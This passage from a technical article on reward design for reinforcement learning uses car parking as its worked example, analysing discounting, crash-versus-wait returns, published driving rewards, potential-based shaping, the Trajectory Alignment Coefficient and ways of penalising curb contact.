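A discount factor of 0.95, which people have used for training in this environment, shrinks the gap between waiting and crashing but doesn't close it. At five steps per second, a reward nine seconds away keeps only a tenth of its value, so the total penalty for waiting levels off at 0.447/0.05 = 8.9 points, still more than the 5.4 for crashing at once. In general, the penalty for waiting is about 20 times the loss per step, while the penalty for crashing at once is one step's loss plus 5. The two are equal at a loss of 0.263 per step, which corresponds to 6.9 meters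 from the bay along $x$. Closer than that, the agent loses less by waiting.

It isn't obvious which column to use. Knox distinguishes the task's discount factor from the one an algorithm uses to keep learning stable. He recommends not discounting in episodic tasks, because people don't discount when they judge outcomes. On this view, the first column describes the task that the reward function defines, and the second is closer to what the algorithm maximizes.

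In the project's documentation on rewards, the Farama Foundation explains that it forbids negative rewards because they may encourage an agent to end an episode early by causing a collision. However, the parking formula further down the same page gives a negative reward at every step.

The notes also state that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Knox's slides add the condition that all trajectories from a given state must have the same length. Parking episodes don't meet this condition because they end at success or a crash. The last column of the table adds 1 point to every step, which makes the step rewards positive. Crashing is now the worst choice, but parking is also a poor one because it ends the episode and the car stops collecting points. The car does best by stopping just outside the success tolerance and collecting 0.88 points per step until time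 runs out. In general, step rewards favor short episodes when they are negative and long episodes when they are positive, regardless of what the designer intended.

In the original version, the crash penalty would have to exceed 223 points to make an immediate crash worse than waiting. But waiting loses so many points that even a penalty of 250 would leave the break-even probability at 13%, and the car should try to park even when it expects to hit the wall 87% of the time. Lowering the acceptable crash risk to 1 in 100 attempts would take a penalty of about 21,000. A simpler remedy is to add an action that lets the car decline the bay and end the episode with a fixed total reward of, say, −20 points. A crash penalty of about 850 would then be enough to reach the same 1-in-100 limit.

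### What published driving rewards favored

Knox and colleagues made the same kind of check on rewards for driving in general. Their 2021 survey covers 19 publications from 2017 to 2020, including every paper on the subject that they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues when they began, plus some from specialized driving venues. They picked 10 of the 19 for close examination, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the researchers for details missing from the papers.

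They organized the work around eight checks. Failing one of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 included hints; none of the 8 examined closely kept them apart from the true reward |
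| 2. Order of outcomes | A run that everyone considers worse gets the higher return | 7 of 9 gave a crash a higher return than standing idle |
| 3. Tolerance for risk | The break-even probability allows more crashes than people would accept | The other 2 failed here |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | The trained agent shows bad behavior that the reward encourages | Nothing blatant; a racing car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of the best line |
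| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no term | No count; passenger comfort is the example |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count; a collision penalty can overlap with a charge for repairs |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Someone adjusted the reward until the agent behaved | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, step length or rules for ending an episode | 9 of the 10 examined closely |

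For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared the return for a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to estimate both returns, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed had the higher return.

The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gives 1 point for each meter of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, as much as the car gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimeter. On a one-kilometer route, a crash at the halfway point returns 501 points and staying parked returns 0. A complete trip returns 1,003, so the reward does discourage crashing somewhat. But the only deterrent is the points the car loses by not finishing, which doesn't discourage an unsafe car from setting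 out.

A reward that Wang and colleagues published in 2020 comes closer to the fault in highway-env. It penalizes the car for driving slower than its desired speed, so sitting still until the time limit scores −3,711. The halfway crash scores +175, even with an explicit collision penalty of 50.

The remaining two reward functions put the outcomes in the right order, so Knox and colleagues worked out their break-even probabilities. One of them, published by Isele and colleagues in 2018, is for crossing intersections. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. With the survey's assumptions about timing, success returns 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting −1. The break-even probability of success is therefore 9.1/10.9, or 83%, which means about one crash in six attempts. This is nearly the same as in the parking example.

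The strictest of the nine came from a 2019 system by Cai and colleagues for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the speed, and its break-even probability is 96%. (The survey's appendix prints −515.71 as the return for a crash, but the 96% follows only from about −2,342, which is what the reward formula gives at the assumed speed.)

To compare these rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted the probabilities into distance driven per collision. The break-even points are 0.11 kilometers for the intersection reward and 1.02 kilometers for the crowd reward. For human drivers, they took the rate of police-reported collisions per kilometer among 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, the age group with the highest rate, and multiplied it by 37 to allow for illegal levels of alcohol. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car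 that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would still score better by driving than by staying parked.

The comparison is rough. Police reports miss minor bumps, which a simulator counts. Some routes were only 20 meters long, so a handful of successful crossings covers very little distance. One of the seven papers that failed the second check was about a racing game, where real-world safety hardly applies. Knox and colleagues also had to assume speeds and route lengths for several papers, and they left out discounting although nearly all the papers used it in training. Such errors matter little next to a factor of 2,000, though, and one crash in six crossings is unacceptable by any measure. More importantly, a break-even point does not measure how a trained car drives. Some of these systems may have driven fairly safely because safe driving also earned the most reward. The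 survey shows what the formulas would have allowed, in papers that are now more than six years old.

### Do heavy penalties freeze learning?

Low collision penalties help the car learn to park. Early in training, it scrapes the curb on most attempts. If the penalty for scraping is high, the car learns to stay where it is, because at its current skill level that earns more reward than trying to park. It then gets no more practice and never improves.

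In the parking example, a large penalty for scraping can, early in training, stop the agent from trying to park. If the reward is 10 for parking and 0 for staying out, a beginner that scrapes in 60% of its attempts and parks cleanly in the rest gains from trying only if the penalty is below 6.7. At a scrape rate of 30% the limit is 23, and at 10% it is 90. A designer who wants no more than one scrape in 100 attempts needs a penalty of 990, which would stop all three learners from trying.

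Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but object to lowering the penalty permanently. In the numbers above, the penalty that a learner can bear depends on how well it already drives, but the harm from a scrape doesn't depend on the driver's skill. The reward function is supposed to describe the task, so it shouldn't depend on the current policy. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The leniency is then temporary shaping, which no longer affects the best policy once it ends.

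The reply seems right in principle but was only a proposal. The same article leaves for future work a demonstration that agents can learn from rewards that pass the first three checks. The parking system by Tao and colleagues gives the reply some support, since easy starting positions helped the beginner without any need to change the reward. A rising penalty also carries a risk. If someone stops the training early because the car already parks well, the final policy comes from a reward that was still too lenient.

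### Scoring a reward function against a person's ranking

Comparing two or three outcomes by hand may expose a gross error, but it doesn't show whether changing the weights has improved the reward function overall. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely the ranking of runs by return matches a person's ranking of the same runs. Computing it requires recorded runs and a calculator but no training.

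A person first ranks a set of runs, or at least says which is better in some of the pairs. The reward function and the discount factor give each run a return, and these returns produce a second ranking. Then one goes through the pairs. $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs that are tied only in the returns, and $Y_0$ those that are tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is

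$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

This is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings. It is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties it reduces to $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$.

For example, among four of the runs from the highway-env table, a reasonable person would rank the one that parks cleanly first, then the one that stops slightly off target, then the one that waits, and the one that crashes into the wall last.

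| Run | Person's rank | Rank by return, no discount | Rank at γ = 0.95 | Rank with 1 added per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks at step 38 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Stops 1.5 m from the center | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Waits 20 m away | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Hits the wall at step 14 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Coefficient** | | **0** | **0.67** | **0.33** |

Four runs make six pairs. Without discounting, the crash has a higher return than the other three runs, so three pairs are in the right order, three are in the wrong order, and the coefficient is 0. At γ = 0.95, only one pair is in the wrong order, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Adding 1 to the reward at every step puts two pairs in the wrong order and gives 0.33.

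The coefficient counts every pair equally and ignores the size of the differences. At γ = 0.95 the only pair in the wrong order is the crash and the wait, which is arguably the worst pair to get wrong, but it counts the same as any other. The 0 in the first column depends partly on a gap of 0.3 points between the crash and the clean maneuver, and a slightly faster parking run would have raised the coefficient to 0.33. A designer should therefore check which pairs disagree as well as the coefficient.

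The ranking can include gambles as well as single runs, so that it also reflects tolerance for risk. Muslimani and colleagues use a driving example with returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, then add a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble's expected return is 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked, and that one disagreement lowers the coefficient to 0.67.

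The result depends on which runs the person sees. If every run ends in a clean park, the check can't detect a reward that is too lenient about crashes. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs that differ visibly in behavior, which they obtained from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their test task, scores from 12 runs correlated closely with scores from 1,200. That task used a grid of only 16 squares, so a parking task may well need more runs.

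In a test of the coefficient, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning chose the better of two reward functions for a small game in which an agent has to find food and water. They were given an expert's ranking of 12 runs. When they saw only the formulas, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient and 95% with an added plot of the two rankings. They also rated the work as less demanding. They seemed to decide faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the timing left out the work of producing the ranking.

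Setting weights is harder than choosing between two finished formulas. In a follow-up from January 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in which a craft must land between two flags. An expert had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the returns their current weights gave both runs in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

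The researchers then trained agents on the participants' final weights. Agents from the group that had the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, against 20% for the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups had only five and six people and the standard errors were around 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Agents trained on Lunar Lander's default weights reached 100%, which suggests that the participants were still some way from a good solution.

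Participants who had the coefficient reported a workload about 30% lower than the other group did. They still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times in the other group. Muslimani and colleagues took this as a reason to have a program fit the weights to the expert's choices.

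## Rewarding progress without changing the goal

A reward function can rank every outcome correctly and still give an untrained agent nothing to learn from. Suppose the car gets 10 points for parking and 0 for everything else. If parking required one specific sequence of ten actions, a car choosing at random among nine actions at each step would find it about once in 3.5 billion attempts. In practice, many sequences lead into a bay, which improves the odds, but a maneuver can also take hundreds of steps.

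Until the first success, training doesn't change the agent's estimates. If every reward has been 0 and every estimate starts at 0, the corrected estimate for any action is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The first success has little immediate effect because the basic update raises only the estimate for the last action, the one that ended in the bay. The estimate for the action before it can rise only at a later update, and so on back to the first action.

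Designers therefore often add shaping rewards for getting closer, such as Klęsk's penalties for distance and angle.

### Points for driving back and forth

Suppose the designer adds 1 point for every meter the car moves closer to the bay. The designer doesn't penalize moving away, because a parking car often has to pull away to straighten up. The car can then gain 5 points by backing off 5 meters and returning to where it started. At 2 meters per second, each round trip takes 5 seconds, so the car can make 20 trips in a 100-second episode and collect 100 points, ten times the reward for parking.

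Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded progress toward the goal, so the agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again and again. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced such bugs to the form of the extra reward and showed which form avoids them.

### The shaping theorem

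In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which should be higher in more promising situations. When the car moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the reward function adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. Here γ is the same discount factor that applies to the rest of the return. The theorem of Ng and colleagues is that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ.

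The proof takes one line of algebra. Let $s_0$ be the starting state and $s_t$ the state after step $t$. The return discounts the extra reward like any other, so over an episode of $T$ steps it adds up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. They cancel, or telescope, and leave

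$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of the final state is 0, the new return is the old return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. The car can't affect where it starts, so this shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. In an episode that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to 0 if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

To rerun the loop, let the potential be minus the distance to the bay in meters. The car starts 5 meters away, moves 1 meter per step or stands still, and gets 10 points for parking. With γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are:

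| Behavior | No hint | 1 point per meter approached | Potential-based hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight in | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Backs off 5 m, returns, then parks | 8.7 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| Backs off and returns forever | 0 | 48.7 | 5.0 |
| Stands still forever | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The last column is the first column plus 5, because $-\Phi(s_0)$ is 5. Driving straight in is again the best choice.

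Single steps still carry extra reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes the same point about steps within a loop in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Backing off from 5 to 6 meters gives 5 − 0.99 × 6 = −0.94 points, and returning from 6 to 5 meters gives 6 − 0.99 × 5 = 1.05. Over the whole ten-step trip, the discounted total is 0.48, exactly what the car would get for standing still for ten steps. This 0.48 is an early part of the 5 points that every policy receives from this starting position, so if the car parks afterward, it collects 0.48 less on the way in.

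A designer might easily leave out the γ in the formula and reward the change in potential, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. At γ = 0.99, a car that drives 5 meters toward the bay and then 5 meters back would gain 0.24 points, because the penalties come later and are discounted more. That is far less than 5, but the guarantee no longer holds.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any extra reward of a different form can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. Other hints may still be harmless in a particular parking lot, but the designer has to check them in each lot, whereas a potential is safe in all of them.

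The theorem implies that adding a potential preserves the goal set by the original reward function, including its mistakes. In highway-env, a car can count as parked with most of its length in the aisle, and adding a potential would leave that pose just as acceptable.

### The last step of an episode

The proof requires the potential of the final state to be 0, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the potential is 20 minus the distance, so that it is positive near the bay, and a programmer sets it to 0 when the car parks but not when time runs out. Ignoring discounting, a car that starts 15 meters away and parks has a return of 10 − 5 = 5. A car that stops 1 meter short and waits until time runs out keeps a potential of 19, so its return is 19 − 5 = 14. If the programmer also sets the potential to 0 when time runs out, the waiting car's return is −5, and the gap between the two returns is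 10, as it was without shaping.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, state that the rule covers episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the general reason. The car's position when time runs out depends on the policy, so a leftover potential adds different amounts to different policies' returns.

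*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of setting the final potential to 0. If parking is the only thing that earns ordinary reward, all failed attempts from the same starting position have the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$. A car that ends up 1 meter from the bay scores no better than one that ends up 20 meters away. The rewards for individual steps still reflect progress, but an algorithm that judges an attempt by its total return can't use that information. The paper's method therefore keeps a nonzero potential at the end, so the shaped reward is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

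MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a documentation page for a driving simulator, describes a similar choice. The simulator rewards the change in the car's position along its lane, so driving backward cancels the reward for driving forward. At the last step, it replaces this reward with a final reward or penalty, so a car that crashes after 100 meters keeps the reward for the distance it covered before that step. This may be intended in driving, where covering distance is part of the goal, but a car that gets close to a parking space and then fails to park has achieved nothing.

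### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about which policy is best, but training may still take very long to find that policy. Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that receives only the ordinary reward but starts with its value estimates raised by the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about how good each situation is, which saves time if the guess is good but takes time to correct if it is bad.

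The negative of the straight-line distance to the bay is often a poor potential for a car. If the bay is on the other side of a row of parked cars, the potential is higher right behind those cars than at the end of the row, where the car can get through. The potential also falls when the car drives past the bay to line up for reversing, although with enough training the car should still learn this move. The negative of the length of the shortest drivable path would be a better potential. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals, such as reaching the spot where the car should begin to reverse.

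Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's value estimates start at the wrong level. Müller and Kudenko tested one on a 25-by-25 grid in which an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. They set each square's potential to the highest return obtainable from it, so the best move always had a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other move had a negative one. The agent only needed to find the moves that gave 0. When all its value estimates started at 1 or at −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it found a good route quickly but took longer to become reliable. Starting them 0.01 away from 0 fixed that.

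The agent compares the results of moves it has tried with its estimates for untried moves. If those estimates start at 1, every move it tries scores lower than the untried ones, so it has to try them all, possibly several times. If they start at −1, a poor move with a reward of −0.01 scores higher than any untried move, so the agent keeps repeating it.

Discounting also gives some of the shaping rewards the wrong sign. If the potential is 20 minus the distance and γ = 0.99, a car 5 meters from the bay that moves 10 centimeters closer in one step gets 0.99 × 15.1 − 15 = −0.05 points, a small penalty for making progress. The reward is positive only if the car moves more than 15 centimeters closer in a step. If the potential is minus the distance, a car 15 meters from the bay that moves 10 centimeters away gains 0.05 points. Müller and Kudenko show that any potential that varies smoothly has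 this problem for small enough movements. Adding a constant to the potential can help, but it also changes the reward on the last step, where the potential drops to 0, and this can make the agent avoid ending the episode or end it anywhere.

Perhaps for these reasons, potential-based shaping is less common in practice than its guarantee suggests. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler hints that lack this guarantee. Most earlier reports of faster learning with potentials came from grids and other small problems.

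### The MathWorks reward, with and without a brake

The worked example from MathWorks rewards closeness directly. At each step, the car receives

$$r = 2e^{-(0.05X^2 + 0.04Y^2)} + 0.5e^{-40\theta^2} - 0.05\delta^2 + 100f - 50g$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the position errors in meters, θ is the heading error and δ the steering angle, both in radians, $f$ is 1 when the car has parked, and $g$ is 1 when it has hit something. Training uses γ = 0.99 and episodes of at most 200 steps.

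The first two terms, for position and heading, guide the car toward the target. The position term is worth almost 2 points at the target and 0.04 points 10 meters in front of it. The heading term is worth 0.5 points when the car is straight, 0.15 when it is off by 10 degrees, and almost nothing beyond 20 degrees. Both terms depend on the car's current position and heading, not on its progress, so a well-placed car receives them again at every step.

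In the original example the car always moves at 2 meters per second. Suppose someone improves the simulator by adding a brake and leaves the reward alone. The car can now stop with its wheels straight and $X$ = 0.8 meters, just outside the success tolerance of 0.75 meters. There it earns

$$2e^{-0.05 \times 0.64} + 0.5 = 1.937 + 0.5 \approx 2.44$$

points per step. Over 200 steps at γ = 0.99 this adds up to 2.44 × 86.6 ≈ 211 points. Moving over by 5 centimeters would earn the bonus of 100 and end the episode. Waiting is worth about twice as much as parking, and it overtakes parking once the car has more than about 54 steps left.

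The training script wouldn't catch this. It stops when the average undiscounted score over five test episodes reaches 100, and a car that waits for a full episode scores about 487, so training would end with a car that never parks.

The original car can't do this, because it can't stay where the reward is high and can at most circle. With the steering at its limit of 45 degrees, a car with a 3-meter wheelbase turns in a circle with a radius of 3 meters. If the center of that circle is 7 meters in front of the target, the car collects about a third of a point per step, or roughly 30 points over an episode, which is much less than the parking bonus. The reward function is therefore sound for this car, but adding a brake would make it unsound.

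The table compares several ways to repair the reward, using the example of a car that has a brake and 200 steps left. The car is either "near" (straight and 0.8 meters off center) or "far" (10 meters in front of the bay and at right angles to it). In the last column, the two hints become a potential that drops to 0 at the end of the episode.

| Behavior | Original reward | Parking bonus of 250 | 2.5 points less per step | Hints as a potential |
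|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near: parks on the next step | 102 | 252 | 100 | 98 |
| Near: waits | 211 | 211 | −5 | −2 |
| Far: waits | 3 | 3 | −213 | 0 |
| Far: crashes on the next step | −50 | −50 | −52 | −50 |

A parking bonus of 250 makes parking better than waiting at this discount factor, but if someone later changes γ to 0.995, waiting is worth 309 points and becomes the better choice again. The higher bonus also makes risking a collision more worthwhile, since the collision penalty is now a fifth of the bonus instead of half.

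Subtracting 2.5 points at every step removes any gain from waiting near the bay. But it brings back the fault in highway-env, where crashing immediately earned a higher total reward than staying far away.

The potential avoids both problems. A car that waits near the bay loses 0.02 points per step, and when time runs out it loses the potential it had built up. Parking is still 100 points better than waiting, and a collision is still 50 points worse.

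The hint is very weak, though, because driving all the way to the target raises the potential by only 2.5 points, compared with a bonus of 100. The theorem allows the designer to multiply the potential by any number, but Müller and Kudenko's analysis gives a practical upper limit. If the value estimates start at 0, the potential should stay below the reward for reaching the goal, because otherwise the step that ends in the bay looks like a loss. The factor here should therefore be less than 40. A factor of 20 would give a potential of up to 50 and leave at least 50 points for the final step.

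Parking designs commonly reward the car for being in a good position. Özkaya and Gauger, for instance, reward the car at each step for standing in the parking lane. Such a reward is harmless as long as the car can't linger, or earns less by lingering than by finishing.

### Overlap records, milestones and easy starts

Three recent parking systems deal with the lack of early successes in different ways. *HOPE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) rewards the car for covering more of the bay than it has before. *Reward-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control in Precision Autonomous Parking* (Suleman, Khan and colleagues, 2025) rewards closeness only after the car has passed a milestone on the way. The planner by Tao and colleagues (January 2026) has no reward for closeness and relies on easy starting positions.

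| System | Setting | Training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Random bays and 253 scenes from a real lot; the car controls speed and steering | 100,000 episodes | 94% to 100%, depending on difficulty |
| Suleman and colleagues | One fixed bay in a 3D simulator; the car controls only the steering | 2 million steps | 91% or 50%, depending on the algorithm |
| Tao and colleagues | 51 tight layouts from real data, all for reversing in | Eight stages of increasing difficulty | 92.2%, or 47 of 51 |

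The success tests differ, so the success rates are weak evidence of which approach is best. Tao and colleagues require the car to be within 20 centimeters and 3 degrees of the target. In the simulator that Suleman and colleagues built, the car has arrived when it touches an invisible object in the bay. Its final distance from the goal averaged 2.2 meters, including failed attempts.

In HOPE, the overlap reward is the amount by which the car's overlap with the bay exceeds its previous highest in the episode, or 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the car reaches an overlap of 0.4, pulls out to 0.1 to straighten up, and returns to 0.7. It gets 0.4 points, then nothing, then 0.3. A potential would have given about 0.4, −0.3 and 0.6, which would penalize an inexperienced agent for a sensible correction. Under HOPE's rule, driving in and out earns nothing more unless the car beats its highest overlap. The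 total overlap reward is at most 1 point, compared with 5 for parking.

The record rule isn't potential-based, since a car that ends halfway into the bay keeps its half point. The reward also depends on the past, because two cars in the same pose may have different records. Jiang and colleagues give the network an image that includes the car's earlier path, which at least makes this information available.

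Their reward function has a second, less carefully designed hint. As printed, it gives the car up to half a point at every step, in proportion to how much of its initial distance to the bay it has covered. A car that covers nine tenths of the distance and waits there gets 0.45 points per step. Over 200 steps at their γ of 0.98, the discounted total is about 22 points, more than four times the reward for parking. The MathWorks reward with a brake has the same fault.

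Yet the trained cars parked. A conventional planner may have helped, since it takes over within 10 meters of the bay whenever it finds a clear path of arcs and straight lines, but success stayed at 89% or higher in every category even when Jiang and colleagues let it take over only in the last meter. They describe the term as a reward for "getting closer", which fits a reward for the change in distance better than it fits the printed formula, so the code may well differ from the paper. If the code does match the paper, training did not find a loophole worth 22 points.

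Suleman and colleagues compared three reward functions for the same car, each with a large reward for parking and a large penalty for a collision. The goal-only version adds a small penalty for every step that ends in neither. The dense version replaces that small penalty with a constant minus a multiple of the distance to the bay. The milestone version keeps the small penalty until the car reaches a marked region from which it can steer into the bay, and then rewards closeness to the bay at each step.

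How well a milestone reward works can depend on the learning algorithm. With this reward, an algorithm that learns only from fresh attempts parked in 91% of tests and collided in the other 9%. An algorithm that also reuses stored attempts parked in only 50% and collided in the rest, although its training took ten times as long.

The evidence that the milestone beats the other two rewards is weaker. Suleman and colleagues report that the agent did not learn effectively with the goal-only or dense reward, and their plots show erratic paths, but they give no success rates for either. Their statistical tests compare total rewards during training, but each total comes from a different formula. Adding 1,000 points to the parking reward would raise the totals without making the car drive better.

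The dense version may have failed partly because of the sign of its reward. Wherever the distance term exceeds the constant, every step has a negative reward, so a quick collision can score higher than a long search. Closer to the parking spot, the reward is positive, so the car can gain by delaying. The milestone version also gives a positive reward at every step after the milestone, so it could have the same problem as the MathWorks reward if the car were able to stop. A subgoal potential would be safer because it would reward the car once for reaching the milestone and take the points back if the car left without parking.

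Tao and colleagues give 3 points for reaching the target and subtract 3 for a collision or for leaving the area. They also subtract 0.01 points for each step and another 0.01 for each change of direction. Training begins with easy starting positions, which they create by driving the simulated car away from its target, so a way back exists. Later stages increase the starting angle as well as the distance, and the last stage uses the starting positions recorded with the real layouts. Without these stages, the same algorithm almost never succeeded.

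In theory, starting the car in easy positions can't change the goal, because the best action in a given situation depends on the rewards that can follow, not on how the car got there. A badly chosen set of starting positions can leave the car unable to park, but it doesn't increase the reward for failing to park.

The stages may also hide a fault in the weights. In the last stage an episode can run for 1,000 steps, which adds up to a penalty of 10 points, while the penalty for a collision is 3. A car that can't find its way into the bay therefore scores higher by crashing early. But episodes last at most 100 steps in the first stage and 200 in the second, so the penalty for running out of time is only 1 or 2 points, less than for a collision. By the time episodes are long enough to make crashing worthwhile, the car has had practice at parking. Someone who copied the reward function without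 the stages would lose this protection.

The method needs well-chosen examples, just as shaping needs a well-chosen potential. The trained planner did worse in open spaces than in tight ones, and Tao and colleagues suspect that its training included too few open spaces. They designed the stages by hand for reversing into a bay, and these stages don't transfer cleanly to parallel parking.

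## Expressing "without touching the curb"

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use the example of running the Boston marathon without getting injured. A runner with that goal still trains, but lengthens the practice runs only gradually. They also point out that averaging the best behaviors for two goals doesn't give the best behavior for the combined goal. The surest way for a car to avoid the curb is to stay away from the bay, while the quickest way to park may clip the curb. Averaging these two behaviors would leave the car in the aisle.

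A designer can include the "without" clause in the task in at least four ways: a penalty for each contact, an episode that ends at contact, a limit on the average number of contacts, or a strict priority on avoiding contact over any gain in parking. To compare them, suppose the car gets 10 points for parking, loses 0.1 points per second, and has three options at a bay. If it touches the curb, it does so only once per episode, halfway through the maneuver, and can still park afterward.

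| Behavior | Time | Contacts per episode | Return, ignoring contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks hastily | 20 s | 0.30 | 8 |
| Parks carefully | 40 s | 0.02 | 6 |
| Declines the bay | 0 s | 0 | 0 |

### A penalty for each contact

With a penalty of $k$ points per contact, the hasty maneuver has an expected return of $8 - 0.3k$ and the careful one $6 - 0.02k$. The careful maneuver is best when $k$ is between 7.1 and 300. Below that range the car parks hastily, and above it the car doesn't park in the bay.

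The penalty is easy to program and works with any learning algorithm. A second contact lowers the reward as much as the first, so a car that has already touched the curb still earns more by not touching it again. *Learning Reliable Parking Policies via Offline Reinforcement Learning with Quantized Action Representations* uses this approach, subtracting a fixed amount when a collision occurs.

The drawback is that the designer has to guess $k$, which sets how much a scrape counts relative to everything else, and the right range depends on the bay. If a narrower bay raises the careful maneuver's contact rate to 10%, any penalty above 60 makes the car choose not to park. A designer who chose 100 because it worked in wide bays would have a car that does not park in bays this narrow.

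The designer also has to decide what counts as one contact. If the simulator runs at ten steps per second and subtracts 50 points in every step with contact, a tire that rests against the curb for three seconds loses 1,500 points. If it subtracts the 50 points only when contact begins, a tire that grinds along the whole length of the bay loses no more than one that taps the curb once. The car might then learn to guide itself into the bay by sliding along the curb.

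### Ending the episode at contact

If contact ends the episode, the car loses any reward it would still have received. The hasty car in the example has lost 1 point for time when it touches the curb, so its return falls from 8 to −1. Its expected return is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 1 = 5.3. The careful car's is 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 2 = 5.84, so careful parking is best even without an explicit penalty for contact.

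This result is partly luck. If the hasty maneuver touched the curb in 20% of episodes instead of 30%, its expected return would be 6.2, the higher of the two. The implicit penalty is about 9 points here because the car was about to park, and the designer can't adjust it without adding an explicit penalty.

The implicit penalty is also smallest where the car is doing worst, because a car with little chance of parking has little reward to lose. If it can't decline the bay and has 90 seconds left on the clock, it will lose 9 points by waiting, which it can avoid by touching the curb and ending the episode. The same fault made crashing attractive in highway-env. The car also never practices what to do after a contact, although a real car that has brushed the curb still has to get off it and finish parking.

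### A limit on the average number of contacts

A constrained decision problem lets the designer state a tolerable number of scrapes directly, without converting it into a penalty. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an ordinary decision process plus a safety constraint. In its most popular form, the designer adds a cost for each step and a limit on the expected total cost:

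$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r$ its expected return, $J_c$ its expected number of contacts per episode, and $d$ the limit. The usual way to solve the problem is to combine the two parts in a formula called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier λ is a number that can't be negative. For any fixed λ, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximizing $L$ is the ordinary task with a penalty of λ per contact. The difference is that the training program adjusts the penalty. After each round of training, it measures the number of contacts per episode and updates

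$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. While the car exceeds the limit, the penalty rises. When the car is below the limit, the penalty falls.

Suppose the designer accepts one contact in 20 episodes, so $d$ = 0.05, and sets η = 10. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the car finds the best behavior for the current penalty in every round.

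| Round | λ | Hasty: 8 − 0.3λ | Careful: 6 − 0.02λ | Car parks | Contacts minus limit | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
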